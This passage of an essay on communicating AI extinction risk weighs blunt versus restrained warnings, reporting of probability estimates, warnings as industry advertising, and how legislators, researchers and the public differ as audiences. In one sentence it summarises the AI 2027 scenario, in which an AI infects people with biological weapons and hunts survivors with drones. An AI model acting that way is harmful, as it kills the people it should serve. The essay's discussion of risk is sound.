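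His evidence is mostly anecdotal. When he and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is impressive for such a blunt book, but praising a book is a much smaller commitment than backing a law. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment.

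Soares also cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz described AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and Soares thinks a bill that asked mainly for annual safety reports encouraged that view. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the outcome fits both explanations.

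In the online discussion of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter argued that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. This is a serious problem for Soares, because if the commenter is right, blunt speakers have had good timing and their success is weak evidence that bluntness persuades people. Soares recalled in the same discussion that he had expected a more explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate.

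Speakers also differ in how strong a warning they can honestly give. Another commenter, reasoning from a 25% risk of catastrophe, said they couldn't honestly call for AI development to stop without specifying how, since a badly managed stop could make things worse. Soares replied to similar doubts that people get lost arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% when they agree that the race to superintelligence is reckless. He thinks they should start with the point they are sure of.

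Soares's advice doesn't depend on the linear hypothesis. He uses "courage" to describe the content of a warning, and he grants that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. A writer could follow his advice calmly and without describing any deaths.

### Starting with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude the opposite, that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and danger to children. They expect the resulting laws to reduce catastrophic risks too. Anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, might lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda.

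They acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without making advanced AI safer. Soares's point about mismatched solutions is hardest to answer here, because a rule that keeps children off chatbots has no effect on a company training a superintelligence. Mandatory safety tests would help more, but only if they covered loss of control, and someone would have to explain to legislators why the tests should cover it.

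*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is also an awkward exception to the case against extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with influencing opinion and policy. They explain that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover has no precedent. Their explanation is plausible, but it implies that people can respond to a catastrophe on this scale if something helps them picture it. A writer might therefore do better to add a real incident, as Engagious did in its second script, than to change the subject to jobs.

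Their paper also appeared ten months before the September 2026 warnings. They used the small number of searches for "AI extinction" as evidence that the subject didn't engage people, but warned that search data are volatile. Coxon's post drew far more attention than they might have expected, though attention alone isn't the public pressure they want.

### Reporting the odds whatever their effect

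Some risk communication specialists think persuasion is the wrong aim. Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy* sets out five rules that the statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues at the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication drew up. The first is "Inform, not persuade", and others include disclosing uncertainties and stating how good the evidence is. According to The Communication Initiative, the aim is to help people understand what is known and decide for themselves.

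A writer who followed these rules would give the best available probability of extinction and not adjust it, whether it terrified readers or bored them. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* describes the usual temptation to cut uncertainty because it "weakens the message". People trust balanced information more, according to *Plus*, so a writer who keeps the uncertainty in may gain some credibility.

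Plain figures can be alarming enough on their own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison is alarming without gruesome detail, and it doesn't overstate the estimate it illustrates.

Nobody can show that an estimate of extinction risk is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 10 of every 100 events she gives a 10% chance happen. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the forecast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such numbers "pseudo-quantification", which makes speculation look like measurement. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99%, while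 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero.

Waiting won't show which forecasters are good, either. If one forecaster puts the risk of extinction this decade at 1% and another puts it at 30%, they give survival a 99% and a 70% chance respectively. If humanity survives, a reader who had trusted the two equally should then favour the first by 99 to 70, so survival would be only weak evidence against the second.

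This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but leaving out figures also creates a problem. "Could" can mean anything from one in a million to near certainty, and readers will supply their own number. Davila Montenegro recommends explaining whether a probability is somebody's judgment or an estimate from a specified model. "One researcher at an AI company personally puts the chance above 10%, and others put it close to zero" is clumsier than "10%", but it gives readers a fairer idea of how much anyone knows.

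### Warnings that double as advertising

Other critics complain that dire warnings help to sell AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds valuable enough to justify them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing, although Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign of this in their experiments.

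In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects more to who gets treated as an expert than to Hubinger's estimate. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say, "Wow. Oh my god."

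These are credibility problems. A reader who thinks an executive is drumming up investment may not be frightened at all, let alone too frightened to listen. Gentler wording wouldn't help much, because an executive who calmly describes his product as powerful enough to need special precautions is still advertising it. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that the hype leaves people unsure what to believe, which is different from being too scared to think.

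An experiment could separate the two explanations by attributing the restrained and forceful warnings either to an executive with shares in an AI company or to a scientist with none. If too much fear is the problem, the restrained version should persuade more people whoever the speaker is. If credibility is the problem, the scientist should persuade more people with both versions. Hewgill and Miller's 1965 experiment on fallout shelters had a similar design, but it was too small to settle the question.

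In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also claims that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Investment grew over those years, but so did AI's abilities and number of users, and Marcus offers no way to separate the warnings' effect from theirs. If he is right, the same warning could persuade voters and attract investors. Campaigners would then have to weigh the two effects against each other, and a milder warning might reduce both.

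Marcus also takes a more nuanced view of Coxon than his title suggests. He accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe, but not Coxon's authority on whether AI will kill everyone. Writers can make the same distinction. An insider can support the claim "Many people who build AI fear it could kill us" from experience, but "AI could kill us" needs an argument that outsiders can check.

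Disclosing the speaker's financial interests would help readers judge a warning. Davila Montenegro recommends it but cautions that a financial interest doesn't prove insincerity. Even a company that asks for strict rules can look self-serving. J. D. Vance, for example, has argued that AI regulation would entrench the companies that already dominate the industry.

### Softening or sharpening for effect

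Climate scientists faced the ethical question decades ago. In 1989, Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists must include every doubt and caveat, but that they also want to prevent disaster. To do that, he said, they need coverage from the media, which favor "scary scenarios" and leave little room for doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and hoped that scientists could be both effective and honest. Critics often left out that hope when they quoted him. The economist Julian Simon even claimed, falsely, that Schneider had advised scientists to consider stretching the truth.

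In his 1996 reply to Simon, Schneider repeated two ways to handle the bind. One is to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The aircraft comparison does this, since a plane with a one-in-10 chance of crashing will probably land. The other is to back up short statements with longer articles and books that include the caveats. RealClimate describes the opposite temptation for scientists, to play down the worst cases because they think the public needs hope.

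Leahy and Gabe argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They were criticising people who privately thought AI development should stop but publicly supported "responsible scaling policies", under which companies keep developing AI subject to safety conditions. One reader replied that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This isn't dishonest unless they misrepresent what they want.

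Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. A campaigner may choose which policy to promote and which true facts to put first, but she shouldn't mislead people about how great she thinks the danger is. If she believes AI will probably kill everyone, she can still campaign for safety audits, but she shouldn't tell a legislator that her main worry is deepfakes.

Warnings about AI extinction should match the speaker's estimate of the risk, however fear affects persuasion. A speaker who puts the risk at 5% misleads people by saying that AI "will" kill them, even if it were proved that stronger fear always persuades more (the linear hypothesis). Proof that fear backfires past a threshold (the inverted U) would be a reason to choose a calmer tone, but wouldn't justify telling people that a 50% risk is remote.

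Writers have the most freedom in choosing their tone, and somewhat less in choosing how vivid to be. In *AI 2027*, the AI infects people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. A scenario that specific is less likely than extinction by AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Readers who find it gripping may overestimate the danger, and those who find the drones far-fetched may dismiss the danger altogether. Writers can reduce both errors by saying that the story is one possibility among many.

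### Legislators, researchers and the public

If Witte is right about efficacy, legislators may tolerate a more alarming message than the public because they can do more about the danger. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's briefings of British parliamentarians for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One in three of them publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

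This is an advocate's account of people who had agreed to a meeting, and nobody tried a milder statement for comparison. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the word "extinction" automatically drives politicians away. García Martínez also tried to be credible by showing lawmakers a 2023 statement about the risk, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, rather than simply asserting the risk herself. When lawmakers suspected the executives of hype, she pointed to scientists with no interest in hyping AI and to employees who had given up valuable shares to speak out.

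Feeling powerless was a problem even in Parliament. Some lawmakers asked how they could manage advanced AI when they hadn't managed to get videos of suicides removed from the internet. García Martínez replied that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology. Other lawmakers assumed a company's board would stop a dangerous project, so they needed an argument about how companies behave more than a grimmer account of the danger.

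AI researchers are likely to judge a warning by its technical argument. Field found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Explaining those ideas might therefore persuade them more than a more frightening warning would, although researchers who already doubt the risk may have less reason to study it. A dramatic scenario could do more harm with researchers than with other audiences, since they are more able to spot a weak step in it.

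Members of the public vary much more in what they know and in how willing they are to listen. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimate of the risk also tended to become more confident in it (a correlation of 0.29), but those people had chosen to attend. In the discussion of *A case for courage*, a biomedicine graduate with no background in AI said that ordinary people engage with a post about the risks and then lose heart because they can't see how to influence anything. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI replied that they had started a local chapter and had some effect on their federal representative's office, despite being "very bad" at organising and lobbying.
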